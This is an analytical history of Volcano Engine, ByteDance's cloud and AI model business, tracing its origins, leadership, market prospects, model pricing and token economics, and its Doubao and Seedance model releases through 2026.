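# The history of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business

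## How ByteDance's internal technology became a cloud business, 2019 to 2022

Volcano Engine (Huoshan Yinqing in Chinese, sometimes written Volcengine) is the business through which ByteDance sells cloud computing and artificial intelligence to other companies. ByteDance, a Beijing company founded in 2012, is better known for consumer apps such as the short-video services TikTok and Douyin (which serves mainland China) and the news app Toutiao. Those apps earn their money from advertising. Lin's *What is ByteDance's new enterprise product Volcano Engine all about?* put advertising at 86% of the company's revenue, which came to more than $17 billion in 2019. Volcano Engine started as an attempt to sell the technology behind the apps. It became a full public cloud in December 2021, and by 2026 its stated strategy was to become the top seller of paid access to AI models.

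A public cloud is computing, storage and software that many customers rent from one provider over the internet. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter *Interconnected*, described its three layers in July 2021. The bottom layer, infrastructure, consists of processors, storage space and network bandwidth. The middle layer, the platform, includes databases, tools for building apps, and systems for data analysis and machine learning. The top layer consists of finished applications such as email or document sharing. A customer can rent from any layer.

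A company with very large apps ends up building much of its own infrastructure. Douyin had 400 million daily users by January 2020, and ByteDance had to store its videos, deliver them and decide who saw which. Cheng explained in *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market* that servers, networks and engineers are expensive to put in place, but each further unit of use costs little, so outside customers help pay for what the company needs anyway. Tan Dai, who runs Volcano Engine, gave the example that raising server utilisation by one percentage point across a million servers is worth a hundred times as much as the same gain across ten thousand, which pays for a strong team to find it.

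Kevin Xu recalled that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, said in 2016 that the company would have to work on databases, cloud computing and chips as it grew. At the time, this was little more than an ambition. Even in mid-2020, ByteDance seemed to Lin to be running on a mix of its own private cloud and other companies' clouds.

### Selling the recommendation system

ByteDance's recommendation system, the software that picks the next video or article for each user, was the first of its technologies that other firms badly wanted. In outline, the system collects data on what each user does (opens, watches to the end, skips, buys) and what each item is (its subject, maker and length). A model uses this data to estimate how likely a given user is to respond to a given item. The system ranks the candidate items by that estimate and shows the user the top of the list. The user's reaction then becomes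 data for the next round.

Much of the difficulty lies in closing the loop quickly. *Monolith* (Wang, 2022), a technical paper from ByteDance, describes how the company's engineers did it. With general-purpose machine-learning software such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, engineers train a model on a batch of old data and then put it into service, where it learns nothing until the next batch. ByteDance's system, also called Monolith, keeps training the model while it is in use. The model stores what it has learned about each user or item as a row of numbers called an embedding. A common way to save memory is to let several users or items share a row, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Monolith instead gives each its own row, and saves memory by dropping rows that have gone stale and filtering out users or items that turn up too rarely. The engineers accepted some loss of reliability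 in exchange for learning in real time. By the time the paper appeared, the system was running inside BytePlus Recommend, a product that ByteDance sold abroad.

A customer's catalogue and its users' tastes differ from Douyin's, so the recommendation system must be tuned for each customer, usually with A/B tests. The operator randomly splits users into two groups, shows one the old ranking and the other the new, and compares a measure such as purchases or time spent. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference can be attributed to the ranking.

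The best-known early result came from Vivo, a Chinese phone maker. Ng reported in *ByteDance to serve enterprise clients with eruption of data via Volcano Engine* that an adapted version of the recommendation engine raised Vivo's advertising revenue per user by 17%. If that figure came from a proper A/B test, the effect is large and would mean that the technology could work outside ByteDance's own apps, which was what buyers most needed to know in 2021. But Ng reported no comparison group, duration or number of users, and the figure appeared around the seller's own launch event. A simple before-and-after comparison would also include any general rise in advertising prices. Revenue per user doesn't show what Vivo paid for the service or whether its users liked the result. The size of the gain also depends on how good Vivo's previous system was.

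An older claim is even less reliable. In 2020 Lin relayed an account that an unnamed Chinese phone manufacturer (possibly Vivo again) had increased its revenue by over 30% through work with ByteDance on "A/A" testing. In an A/A test both groups get the same version, to check that the measuring method does not find differences where there are none. Such a test cannot raise revenue by itself. The tests may have been A/B tests, but even then the 30% figure would be weak evidence.

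### When Volcano Engine began

Published founding dates for Volcano Engine range from 2019 to the summer of 2021, mostly because writers have counted different events as the start.

Ng dated the first outside use to 2019, when ByteDance gave a limited number of Chinese companies access, before the service had a public brand. Pandaily's *ByteDance To Launch Cloud Service Volcano Engine* traced the service to an earlier name, Byte Cloud, for which ByteDance had registered an account on the messaging app WeChat in November 2019. A small public beta followed in February 2020, around when the service was renamed Volcano Engine. The terms of service listed the developer as the ByteDance subsidiary that makes Feishu, the company's workplace software (Lark outside China), so the cloud seems to have been developed alongside the office tools. The beta had nine functions, mostly related to video, such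 as live broadcasting, video on demand, conferencing and image handling.

The formal launch on 22 June 2020 introduced a catalogue under a public name, with twelve products in four areas, which Lin listed as smart applications, visual intelligence, data intelligence and multimedia. Haier, Hisense and Samsung were among the first customers. Hisense used the gesture recognition from ByteDance's video filters to let people control a television by hand. Customers could not rent a plain server, and a spokesperson insisted that ByteDance had no current plans to enter the cloud industry. Lin was sceptical, with good reason. The company had applied for the trademark "Bytecloud" the year before, and it had previously denied planning a standalone search app, then released one within half a year.

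According to SegmentFault, a Chinese site for software developers, Volcano Engine held its first brand press conference on 10 June 2021, "after a year of low-key operation". ByteDance said that day that the business had already been operating for a year and had the retailer JD.com, Vivo and the carmaker Geely as clients (Euronews, 2021). Many English-language reports nevertheless treated the event as the start of the business. *ByteDance launches Volcano Engine brand to offer its ‘secret’ to businesses* and Data Center Dynamics' *ByteDance to offer cloud services on its Volcano Engine* both gave that date, and Caixin's *ByteDance’s Cloud Unit Lures AI Ventures With New Products* (2023) still gave 2021 as the launch year. The new element in June 2021 was the plan to add a public cloud, which Ng expected in September or October.

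Volcano Engine released its full range of cloud products on 2 December 2021. Pandaily's *ByteDance's Cloud Service Volcengine Releases Full Range of Cloud Products* (2021) reports a total of 78 services, which for the first time included basic infrastructure, the bottom layer of a cloud. It therefore makes sense to date Volcano Engine's founding as a business to June 2020 and its start as a full cloud to December 2021, and to treat the 2019 trials as precursors.

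### Tan Dai, Yang Zhenyuan and the new business unit

Yang Zhenyuan, a ByteDance vice president in charge of algorithms and data technology, was the early public face of the project. At the June 2021 event, he compared Volcano Engine to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business Amazon developed out of tools for its own engineers. He said outside companies had been asking for years to use ByteDance's technology.

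It is less clear who ran the unit day to day in its first eighteen months. Lin quoted a Xiao Mo as head of Volcano Engine at the June 2020 launch. A year later, Kevin Xu wrote that the leader was the former chief executive of CaiCloud, an independent cloud company that ByteDance had bought in August 2020 and merged, with its staff and product, into the new unit. By December 2021 the head was Tan Dai, whose title Gabriella gave as general manager in *ByteDance launches cloud computing targeting V2X field*. Tan was president by April 2023 and still held that post in mid-2026. The three may have been successive heads, or one of the first two may have led only part of the business, but Tan was in charge when the full cloud went on sale.

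By then Volcano Engine had also risen within ByteDance. On 2 November 2021 the company's new chief executive, Liang Rubo, announced a reorganisation into six business units whose leaders would report directly to Liang. KrASIA's *TikTok owner ByteDance reshuffles major businesses into six sections* named Volcano Engine as the core of one of them. CGTN's *ByteDance to establish six business units in reorganization* (2021) called the same enterprise unit BytePlus, which is the brand for customers outside China.

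In November 2021 the business technology site Verdict, citing Chinese reports, said that Volcano Engine had raised its registered capital from 10 million yuan to 1 billion yuan (about $160 million). Registered capital is the amount a Chinese company's owners commit to put in. It signals intent to customers and partners but is a poor guide to what the owners actually spend.

BytePlus dates from June 2021. According to Engadget's *TikTok's AI is now available to other companies*, it was based in Singapore, with a presence in Hong Kong and London, and its services included the recommendation algorithm, computer vision and automated translation. Its first clients included the American fashion app Goat, the Singaporean travel site WeGo and the Indonesian shopping startup Chilibeli, according to Xu Wei (2021) in *ByteDance Denies FT Report It Is Selling TikTok’s AI to Other Firms*. The *Financial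 Times* had reported that BytePlus was selling some of the AI behind TikTok, and ByteDance replied that it provided technical services and did not sell algorithms or code.

A customer of such a service sends in its data and gets rankings back, while the software stays with ByteDance. This hardly matters to the customer, but it may have mattered a good deal to ByteDance, because in 2020 China changed its export rules to give itself a say over any transfer of TikTok's algorithm to foreign buyers. The Trump administration was pressing at the time for a sale of TikTok's American business.

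### Could a latecomer succeed?

At the December 2021 launch, Volcano Engine aimed to bring 100,000 customers online within three years with the help of 1,000 partners. It offered ByteDance's own servers and AI chips through the cloud. It also advertised that its data centres used 16 units of electricity for cooling and other overheads for every 100 that reached the computers, against an average of 59 elsewhere. If these figures are accurate, its data centres used about 27% less electricity for the same computing. Tan chose connected cars as the main field, and Volcano Engine already had Changan, NIO and Geely's technology affiliate ECARX as customers.

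The unit also wanted to become China's fourth big cloud, after Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. That place was taken. In the third quarter of 2021, Canalys' *China’s cloud infrastructure services spend grows 43% in Q3 2021* put Baidu fourth, and the four leaders together at 80% of spending, with Alibaba alone at 38.3%. (Verdict gave Alibaba about 60%, which is hard to square with Canalys's count.)

*ByteDance's Volcano Engine Supercharges AI Offerings With Major Model Upgrades* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported in August 2025 a still larger goal of RMB 100 billion in annual revenue by 2030, if the economy stayed favourable. It did not say when ByteDance first set the goal, so it is unclear whether it dates back to the founding. The goal would have looked very large in 2020, since the whole Chinese public cloud market in 2018 was less than RMB 44 billion, according to the figures Lin cited.

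The case for optimism began with the market's expected growth. Canalys forecast that Chinese spending on cloud infrastructure would rise by 25% a year and reach $85 billion in 2026, which implies a market of roughly $28 billion in 2021. Providers outside the top four held a fifth of that market, worth between $5 billion and $6 billion a year, and that amount would triple by 2026 if it grew at the same rate as the market. Tan told a Chinese newspaper that "the cloud computing market still has great room" and promised not to start a price war, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Says 'No' to Price Wars After Entering Public Cloud Turf*.

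Kevin Xu thought the idea was a good one for another reason. Amazon and Alibaba had begun by renting out machines and moved up towards software, while Microsoft and Tencent had begun with office software and messaging and moved down. In his view, ByteDance could start in the middle, with a recommendation engine that nobody else had, and use it to draw customers to its other services. As a newcomer without sales relationships or a reputation for support, it had to lead with its best technology.

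ByteDance also had strong motives for entering the cloud business. Caixin's *Amid Platform Crackdown, TikTok-Owner ByteDance Looks to the Cloud* (2021) described the launch in the context of Beijing's tightening regulation of consumer internet companies, which made income from outside its apps more attractive.

Xu doubted that ByteDance had the patience for the cloud business. Cloud customers take years to win, and by Xu's account AWS and Alibaba Cloud had each needed more than ten years to turn a modest profit. ByteDance was used to hits, and Xu could imagine it cutting the cloud unit's funding, or closing it, if it wasn't a hit after a few years. Tan has since told Cheng, in the interview *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*, that Volcano Engine sought scale with a gross margin from its first day, meaning that sales had to exceed the direct cost of providing the services.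 If it achieved that margin in the early years, the unit would have been easier to defend inside ByteDance, but Tan gave no figures.

ByteDance also faced more mundane obstacles. In June 2021 it had only one data centre from which to rent out infrastructure, in Zhangjiakou near Beijing. Established rivals were already finding the home market so crowded that they were building abroad, according to Caixin's *What’s Darkening the Skies for China’s Cloud Kingpins* (2021), published that summer. One of Lin's reasons for entering the business was that enterprise income is steady, because IT managers who have a reliable product see little point in risking a new one. That reluctance was a disadvantage for a latecomer, since most of those managers already had another provider in 2021.

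The comparison with AWS has the same problem. Amazon helped create the market it came to lead, whereas ByteDance was entering one in which four companies took four-fifths of the spending. The evidence in 2021 better supported a profitable niche in recommendation, video and data tools than another general-purpose cloud. To build a general-purpose cloud, ByteDance needed customers to move their basic computing to it, and a good recommendation engine gave them only a weak reason to do that.

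### The first full year

ByteDance is a private company and did not publish Volcano Engine's revenue, so it is hard to say how the cloud business did financially in 2022. According to a memo to investors, which Bloomberg described in the South China Morning Post, the whole group's revenue rose from around $60 billion in 2021 to more than $80 billion in 2022, with TikTok and Douyin drawing the users and advertisers. Even a successful young cloud business would have been a very small share of that total.

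Other small cloud providers lost revenue in 2022. Sales fell by 32% to 2 billion yuan at UCloud, an independent provider (Caixin, *Ucloud Technology Co.,Ltd. Posted 419.4 Million Yuan Net Loss in 2022*, 2023), and by 28% to 305 million yuan at QingCloud, another independent (Caixin, *Qingcloud Technologies Corp. Posted 244.1 Million Yuan Net Loss in 2022*, 2023). Both companies' losses narrowed as their sales fell, so they may have been dropping unprofitable contracts, and the figures don't show whether any of that business went to ByteDance. They do suggest that overall market growth did not protect providers outside the top group, though Volcano Engine had a parent company that could support it through such a year.

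The sceptics of 2021 were closer to right about the general cloud business. At the end of 2023, KrASIA wrote in *2023 was a year speckled with setbacks for ByteDance, but why?* that Volcano Engine and Feishu did not compete on the same level as Alibaba or Tencent. In early 2026, more than four years after the launch, Ramesh put ByteDance's share of the broader Chinese cloud market at about 3%.

After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, Chinese companies rushed to train their own large AI models and needed a great many processors, a sudden new kind of demand that neither camp in 2021 had allowed for. Tan said in April 2023 that Volcano Engine would not build such models itself and would sell computing power to the companies that did, according to *ByteDance's Cloud Computing Unit Volcano Engine Says It Won't Develop Large AI Models* (Lv, 2023).

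## How Volcano Engine sells access to AI models

Companies that wanted to train their own models were a limited market. By June 2023, Tan said, manufacturers, banks and retailers were also asking what a finished model could do for their marketing or customer service. Volcano Engine launched Volcano Ark, a platform that let these businesses use a model without building one. The industry calls this model-as-a-service, or MaaS.

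At first Volcano Ark sold other organisations' models, because ByteDance's own were at an early stage. Alibaba and Tencent were already selling theirs. Zou (2023), in *Bytedance Launches AI Cloud Service Platform Volcano Ark*, counted seven suppliers, among them the start-ups Baichuan and MiniMax and the Fudan University team behind a model called MOSS. Customers could test the models against each other, fine-tune one (train it further on their own examples), and then send it requests. MiniMax also rented Volcano Engine's machines.

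Access was by invitation, starting with companies in finance, cars and retail. More than a dozen ByteDance teams had also tried the platform. Feishu's team used it for an office assistant, the team behind the video editor CapCut for marketing copy, and an e-commerce team for customer service. Zou places the e-commerce team at TikTok, but Douyin's shopping business seems likelier. Tan said that if ByteDance's own model builders did well, their work would probably be sold on the platform too.

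In May 2024, Volcano Engine began selling access to Doubao, ByteDance's own family of models. The company could now set the price of the model, and its engineers could tune the model and the machines together. According to Cheng, Volcano Engine also made token consumption a core measure of the business and changed its sales incentives so that a sale of model access counted several times as much as a traditional cloud sale of the same value.

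### From a request to a bill

The customer's software sends text or an image to Volcano Ark over the internet, and the platform converts it into tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a small patch of an image. The model first processes the whole input at once, which is called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decode. Each new token depends on everything before it, so the machine stores intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step.

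Prefill mostly needs fast calculation, while decode mostly needs fast memory. Volcano Engine therefore splits the phases and runs each on processors that suit it. Cheng names this split and the cache as the main techniques behind the low prices of 2024.

Doubao 2.1 Pro, the flagship model of June 2026, cost RMB 6 per million tokens of input and RMB 30 per million of output, according to Jiemian News (界面新闻) in *对话火山引擎谭待* (2026). Input still in the platform's cache from recent processing cost RMB 1.2 per million tokens. A lighter version, Turbo, cost half as much as Pro.

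Suppose a programming assistant sends 20,000 tokens of code and instructions and gets 1,000 tokens back. The input costs RMB 0.12 and the output RMB 0.03, for a total of RMB 0.15, or about two US cents. If the assistant sends a follow-up request and 18,000 of the 20,000 input tokens are in the cache, the second request costs a little over RMB 0.06. Caching saves a lot of money for software agents, which work through a task in many steps and resend much of the same material each time.

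### Busy machines and scarce chips

As with other cloud services, most of the cost of providing AI models is in the servers, which cost nearly as much when idle as when busy. For example, a hypothetical server might cost RMB 100 an hour to own and run and be able to produce 100 million tokens in that hour. Its tokens would cost RMB 1 per million at full load and RMB 4 per million at a quarter of that load. A provider needs enough servers for its busiest hour, so steady use is worth more to it than the same amount of use in bursts.

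Caching and splitting requests also require their own software and staff, which Cheng notes can cost as much at low volumes as the computing they save. In 2024, a smaller rival could match Volcano Engine's prices but could not get its own costs as low.

ByteDance's own apps add to the volume, since the Doubao chatbot, the image and video app Dreamina, Douyin and Feishu all use the company's models. The market researcher IDC excludes that use from Volcano Engine's market share, but according to Cheng it still affects the unit's costs. TMTPost (钛媒体), in *MaaS，到底给中国云厂商带来了什么？*, similarly argued that big Chinese internet companies keep their processors busy and run less risk of building too much capacity as they move their own search, advertising and recommendation systems to newer models.

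Neither source includes a figure for the saving, but cloud customers and ByteDance's consumer apps may be busiest at different times. Tan told Cheng, in *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices, will decide the MaaS race*, that customers now use Seedance, ByteDance's family of video-generation models, more than twice as heavily on weekdays as at weekends. Earlier video models had been busier at weekends, as entertainment products tend to be. If the consumer apps still peak in leisure hours, the same machines could serve both, but it is unclear how far ByteDance pools them.

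Sharing processors doesn't help when there are too few of them. In 2023, American export restrictions had already made the best Nvidia processors scarce in China, and Zou saw an advantage for Volcano Engine in ByteDance being one of the few Chinese companies with more than 10,000 Nvidia processors. Volcano Engine still ran short in early 2026. After Seedance 2.0 was released in February, some users queued for hours to make a clip of little more than ten seconds, Wang Xiaojuan (王小娟) reported in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔*. Volcano Engine steered the limited capacity towards business customers who had signed contracts. Developers waited at least two months for the model to go on general sale. Tan attributed the delay to work on copyright protection, but the shortage may also have contributed.

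By June, Tan was saying that computing power did not limit sales of Seedance alongside the coding models. The video model uses a different design, called diffusion, that relies less on the fast memory found in top processors, so Volcano Engine can run it on lower-end chips. Tan also told Jiemian News that a large share of the unit's processors were Chinese-made, but could not recall the percentage. The technical argument is plausible. It means that the two kinds of model need not compete for the same chips, but Volcano Engine could still have too few chips for both.

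### Prices from 2024 to 2026

When Volcano Engine began selling Doubao in May 2024, it priced the model 99.3% below the prevailing industry level. Cheng gives the discount but not the price in yuan, which is usually given as RMB 0.0008 per thousand input tokens, or RMB 0.8 per million. This implies that others were charging around RMB 114 per million. Rivals soon cut their prices to similar levels.

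Volcano Engine then began to charge different rates for different ranges of context length, the amount of material the model has to take into account at once. It also introduced a savings plan that combines a customer's use of several models, so a discount earned on text can offset the cost of experimenting with video.

In October 2025 an updated Doubao 1.6 gave customers another way to spend less by letting them choose among four lengths of "thinking", the extra text that many models generate to work through a problem before they answer. Customers pay for the tokens in this text. According to *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*, a company announcement reposted by datayuan, thinking improved results by 31% on average, but customers turned it on for only 18% of use because it was slow and expensive. The company said that at the low setting, the updated model produced 77.5% fewer output tokens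 than before with no loss of quality.

At the June 2026 conference Volcano Engine no longer stressed price cuts. Its new flagship model cost RMB 6 per million input tokens, seven and a half times the 2024 price. The new model is much more capable, so the comparison does not show an ordinary price rise, and RMB 6 is still only about a twentieth of what others once charged, as implied by the 2024 discount. Volcano Engine said the model cost nearly 80% less overall to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier in the year it had also said it would not join the companies raising prices during the computing shortage, though that promise did not prevent it from charging more for each new model.

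Tan said that prices follow value. He told Cheng that in 2024 "models were only worth that much at the time". In Deng's Chinese version of the interview, *专访火山引擎谭待* (邓, 2026), Tan added that models could only chat then. By 2026 they could write software and make advertisements. If a second of advertising once cost 100 yuan to film and Seedance makes it for a few yuan, the customer will pay. Tan's rule of thumb was that customers switch when the benefit is at least two or three times the cost of switching.

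This explanation fits 2026 better than 2024. Tan has elsewhere said that Volcano Engine made the original cut because cheaper models would lead to more applications, and that it decided to cut prices all the way once it saw that its technology could bring costs down. That seems the better account, because a wish for volume can explain why Volcano Engine charged so much less than others did for similar chatbots, while value only limits how much a seller can charge.

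### Did the low prices lose money?

Some observers think Volcano Engine bought its market share with subsidies. Tan recalled that when the unit made model access its most important business, many in the industry still thought selling tokens lost money. He called selling tokens a very healthy business in June 2026, when asked about a competitor's view that selling tokens alone was unhealthy.

The main evidence for Tan's view is a reported gross margin above 55% on model access in the first half of 2026, on revenue of about RMB 4.8 billion. The source of the margin figure is unclear. On 3 November, TMTPost (钛媒体), in *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*, attributed it to unnamed media reports. Later that month, Guangzhui Intelligence (光锥智能), in *Token经济时代，中国云厂商开始分道扬镳* (2026), printed it right after IDC's market data, which makes IDC look like the source, but the IDC data that TMTPost described covered revenue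 and token use. Neither article traces the margin to ByteDance.

TMTPost argued that a company using subsidies to buy market share would not have such a margin. If the figure is right, that is a fair point about 2026. But the margin tells us little about 2024, because Volcano Engine was selling something else by 2026. According to Tan, more than half of its model revenue that year came from Seedance.

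Seedance may well be much more profitable than text. Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), in *AI从业者：字节Seedance2.0毛利率或达90%* (2026), relayed a press report of a 70% gross margin on Seedance 2.0 and guesses by people in the industry of 90%. At a 70% margin, if Seedance brought in half of the revenue, everything else would need a margin of 40% for the overall margin to reach 55%. If it brought in three-quarters, everything else would need only 10%. TMTPost estimated that language models supplied only about 11% of Volcano Engine's model revenue in that half-year, so the text business could have been losing money without the overall margin revealing it.

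Gross margin also excludes research costs, and it depends on how ByteDance divides the cost of shared machines. An unnamed industry source told Guangzhui Intelligence that computing alone for the Doubao app used to cost RMB 100 million a day. The app is not part of Volcano Engine, so Volcano Engine's margin looks better when ByteDance assigns more of the shared cost to the app. On this evidence, model access probably covered its direct costs in 2026, largely because of video, but it is unclear whether it did so in 2024.

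### Why tokens and revenue can move apart

Volcano Engine also sells video by the token, at a very different price. DoNews' *火山引擎*, a running list of news items, lists the price of Seedance 2.0 on 5 March 2026, before general sale, at RMB 46 per million tokens, or about RMB 1 per second of video. TMTPost reported the same price in November, and RMB 28 per million tokens when the customer supplies video as input.

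| What the customer pays for | RMB per million tokens | Multiple of the 2024 text price |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao text input, May 2024 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro, cached input | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro, new input | 6 | 7.5 |
| Seedance 2.0, with video input | 28 | 35 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro, output | 30 | 37.5 |
| Seedance 2.0, without video input | 46 | 57.5 |

Volcano Engine thus charged about 57 times as much for a token of new video as it had for a token of text input in 2024. This ratio exaggerates the present gap because it compares one model's output with another model's input two years earlier. A token of new video costs about one and a half times as much as a token of output from Doubao 2.1 Pro. These ratios don't measure profit, since video and text tokens take different amounts of computing.

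By TMTPost's calculation a 15-second clip at 720p resolution uses about 309,000 tokens and costs about RMB 14. At the 2024 text price, a customer would have had to send a billion tokens to spend RMB 800. The same RMB 800 buys about 56 clips, which use only 17 million tokens. If the first customer left and the second arrived, Volcano Engine's revenue would stay the same and its token count would fall by 98%. (The clip customer's real cost is higher than the list price suggests, because it may take several attempts to get a usable clip.)

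The Chinese market as a whole followed a similar pattern. TMTPost calculated from IDC data that revenue per million tokens rose from about RMB 2.0 in the first half of 2025 to about RMB 3.7 a year later, even though the price war in text continued. Video supplied about a third of the revenue but, if every provider charged the same as Seedance, only 3% or 4% of the tokens. The thinking settings of October 2025 lower token consumption, so a customer who gets the same answer with 77.5% fewer output tokens appears to use the service less. Tan talked mainly about token consumption when the market was new, but now calls token revenue the most important measure.

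### Ten times the size, if customers stay

Tan expects AI cloud to become ten times as large as traditional cloud. Tan told Cheng that the traditional market might be worth $100 billion now and the same later, while AI cloud might reach $1 trillion. Tan's reasoning is that software agents will do much of the work, using servers, databases and applications, so traditional cloud will become part of AI cloud. Tan compared chasing the traditional market to making a big push into desktop search in 2012, the year ByteDance was founded.

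Tan gave these round numbers without a date, and has a business interest in them. Sales of model access in China came to RMB 10.6 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $3 billion a year, and would have to grow roughly 300-fold to reach a trillion dollars on their own. AI cloud also includes rented processors, so the real gap is smaller. Tan also said the market was still growing fivefold to tenfold a year. At that rate, 300-fold growth would take between two and a half and four years, but few markets keep growing that fast once they are large. The whole Chinese public cloud was growing only 8% to 11% a year, according to the figures TMTPost cited in July 2026.

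Even if the market grows that much, Volcano Engine may not keep its position in it. A developer can often replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code, and Volcano Ark itself began as a place to compare suppliers. If customers switch to whichever model is best, a provider's lead could last only until a rival releases a better one.

Tan replied that cloud computing started the same way. Renting out servers created no loyalty either, and customers became hard to move only after providers added other products around the servers. A company that uses a model only to write code faster can leave easily, Tan conceded, but one that has built the model into its security or other core production systems cannot. TMTPost's July article explained in more detail why leaving is hard. A customer may spend months fine-tuning a model on its own data and connecting agents to a database on the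 same platform, and it cannot transfer all of that work to a competitor. It also tends to buy storage and security products from the provider along the way.

As evidence, Tan cited the 100 business customers that had each used more than a trillion tokens by December 2025. Six months later, virtually none had left. That is encouraging for Volcano Engine, but six months is a short time, and a company can remain a customer while sending most of its new work to other providers. A stricter test would be whether large customers keep their spending on Volcano Ark when a rival has a clearly better model.

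## How the Force conference and a 2026 reorganisation put AI models first

Volcano Engine introduces many of its new models at the Force conference (原动力大会), an event for customers and developers. It was using the name by April 2023, though the series may have begun earlier. Since 2024 it has held the conference twice a year, in Beijing in May or June and in Shanghai in December.

| Edition | Main releases | What Volcano Engine wanted customers to do |
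|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2023 | A new version of its machine-learning platform | Train their own models on rented processors |
| 15 May 2024 | The Doubao family of models | Build applications on ByteDance's models at very low prices |
| 18 December 2024 | A Doubao model that interprets images | Send pictures as well as text |
| 11 June 2025 | Doubao 1.6 and Seedance 1.0 Pro | Build software agents |
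| 18 December 2025 | Doubao 1.8 and Seedance 1.5 Pro | Run agents on its cloud and spread spending over several models |
| 23 June 2026 | Doubao 2.1 Pro and Turbo, with a preview of Seedance 2.5 | Use models for everyday programming, office work and film production |

The biggest change came between the first two rows. Thirteen months after Tan promised that Volcano Engine would not build large models, it was selling Doubao. Strictly speaking, the promise held, because a separate ByteDance research team called Seed builds the models. But that distinction made little difference to a start-up that rented Volcano Engine's machines, because it now had a competitor within ByteDance.

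Volcano Engine does not seem to have announced a winter Force conference for 2026 by early December. The last two both opened on 18 December, so one could still take place.

ByteDance also releases important models between conferences. Seedance 2.0, its most commercially successful model, came out in February 2026. On 9 November ByteDance released an image model, Seedream 5.5, which could make a hundred edits in a row without changing a pixel outside the edited area, according to TMTPost's *字节跳动发布豆包图像模型Seedream 5.5*. A speech model with finer control of emotion followed around 1 December (ITBear's *火山引擎推出Seed TTS 3.0 情感控制与声音复刻升级*, 2026).

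### Doubao 2.1 and the comparison with Claude

The theme of the June 2026 conference was a "tipping point" (质变点), the level at which a model becomes good enough for real production work. According to Tan in TMTPost's *豆包大模型2.1发布，Coding能力进入国际第一梯队* (2026), Seedance 2.0 was the first video model to reach it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to reach it in programming and agents. Volcano Engine said its new flagship, Doubao 2.1 Pro (in full, Doubao-Seed-2.1 Pro), had now reached it too.

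Reports differed on which Claude model Doubao 2.1 had matched. Caijing's *豆包大模型2.1发布，Seedance 2.5将于7月上线* (2026) said it beat Opus 4.6 on several tests, while Zhidongxi's (智东西) *字节掀桌！豆包2.1成本暴砍80%，编程追平Claude Opus 4.7* said it matched the later Opus 4.7 in programming. Volcano Engine based the second comparison partly on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Ji Chuan's (纪川) *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (2026) described the result as close to Opus 4.7. Tan told Cheng that the model had reached the level of Opus 4.6 and could surpass it in coding.

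Volcano Engine also published results from other tests. Doubao 2.1 Pro scored 59.8 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, ahead of Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On NL2Repo-Bench, where a model writes a whole code repository from a description, it scored 47 and beat GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Doubao was nearly as good as Opus 4.7 at operating a desktop computer and much better at operating a phone, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026).

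These are the seller's own figures, and the rival models vary from test to test. Ji's account of NL2Repo-Bench omits Opus 4.7, which may have done better. Volcano Engine's price comparison included models from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic already had a newer model than the ones in the main performance claims. Agents' Last Exam, which covers difficult professional tasks, may be a better test because, as ByteDance pointed out, it was too new for developers to have tuned their models for it. But the company claims only a place in the leading group (Yang Liang 杨亮, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*).

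At the conference Volcano Engine also demonstrated a chip-design task. Doubao 2.1 Pro ran for almost 18 hours, went through nine rounds of revision and wrote more than 1,300 lines of code describing the hardware. The design passed simulation and could recognise handwritten digits. Zhidongxi reported that such a job usually takes three to five senior engineers several weeks. This was a single run selected for the demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the model fails.

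Hong Dingkun, a ByteDance vice president for technology, gave the audience more sobering figures, according to Hu Min's Leiphone article *火山引擎下半年往哪发力？* (胡敏, 2026). Over the previous six months, AI had written over 90% of the code at the team behind Trae, ByteDance's programming tool, but the amount of work each person completed had risen by only about 60%. When ByteDance gave several models the same internal task, their code was generally correct more than 80% of the time but did much worse on reliability and ease of maintenance. The results clearly improved only after engineers supplied rules about the software's structure and a record of what the team had learned. A customer who chose a model on its benchmark scores could easily overestimate the savings.

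The June 2026 comparison with Claude is now out of date. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google has released Gemini 4. ByteDance has also opened its office agent, Doubao Work, to models from Chinese rivals. The agent had mainly offered Doubao 2.1 Pro and Lite until 12 November, when it added Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to MyDrivers (快科技), in *豆包工作宣布接入多款第三方模型！含Kimi K3.1 Pro、DeepSeek V4.1 Flash等* (2026). ByteDance explained that users need different levels of quality, speed and cost for different tasks. That is reasonable, and Volcano Ark also started out with a choice of suppliers, but the change suggests that ByteDance did not expect its own models to be the best choice for every office task.

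For customers who don't want to wait for the next flagship, Volcano Engine offers Doubao-Seed-Evolving, a version of Doubao 2.1 that it planned to update two to four times a month. It is meant mainly for heavy users of programming tools and agents. Tan told Cheng that some companies want no surprises, "whether good or bad", and should stay with the ordinary 2.1, while others always want the newest model. An update can change how a model responds to the same request, so a company that has built software around the Evolving version may have to retest that software every week or two. Tan said that users of the Evolving version were not guinea pigs and that each update would go through rigorous evaluation.

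### Seedance 2.0 and the copyright disputes

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026, shortly before the Lunar New Year. Users soon shared realistic clips of well-known actors and film characters. Disney and other Hollywood studios accused ByteDance of infringing their copyright, and in March ByteDance reportedly suspended the model's global launch. A 25 March item in DoNews' list *豆包大模型* confirms that Seedance 2.0 was not yet on sale abroad.

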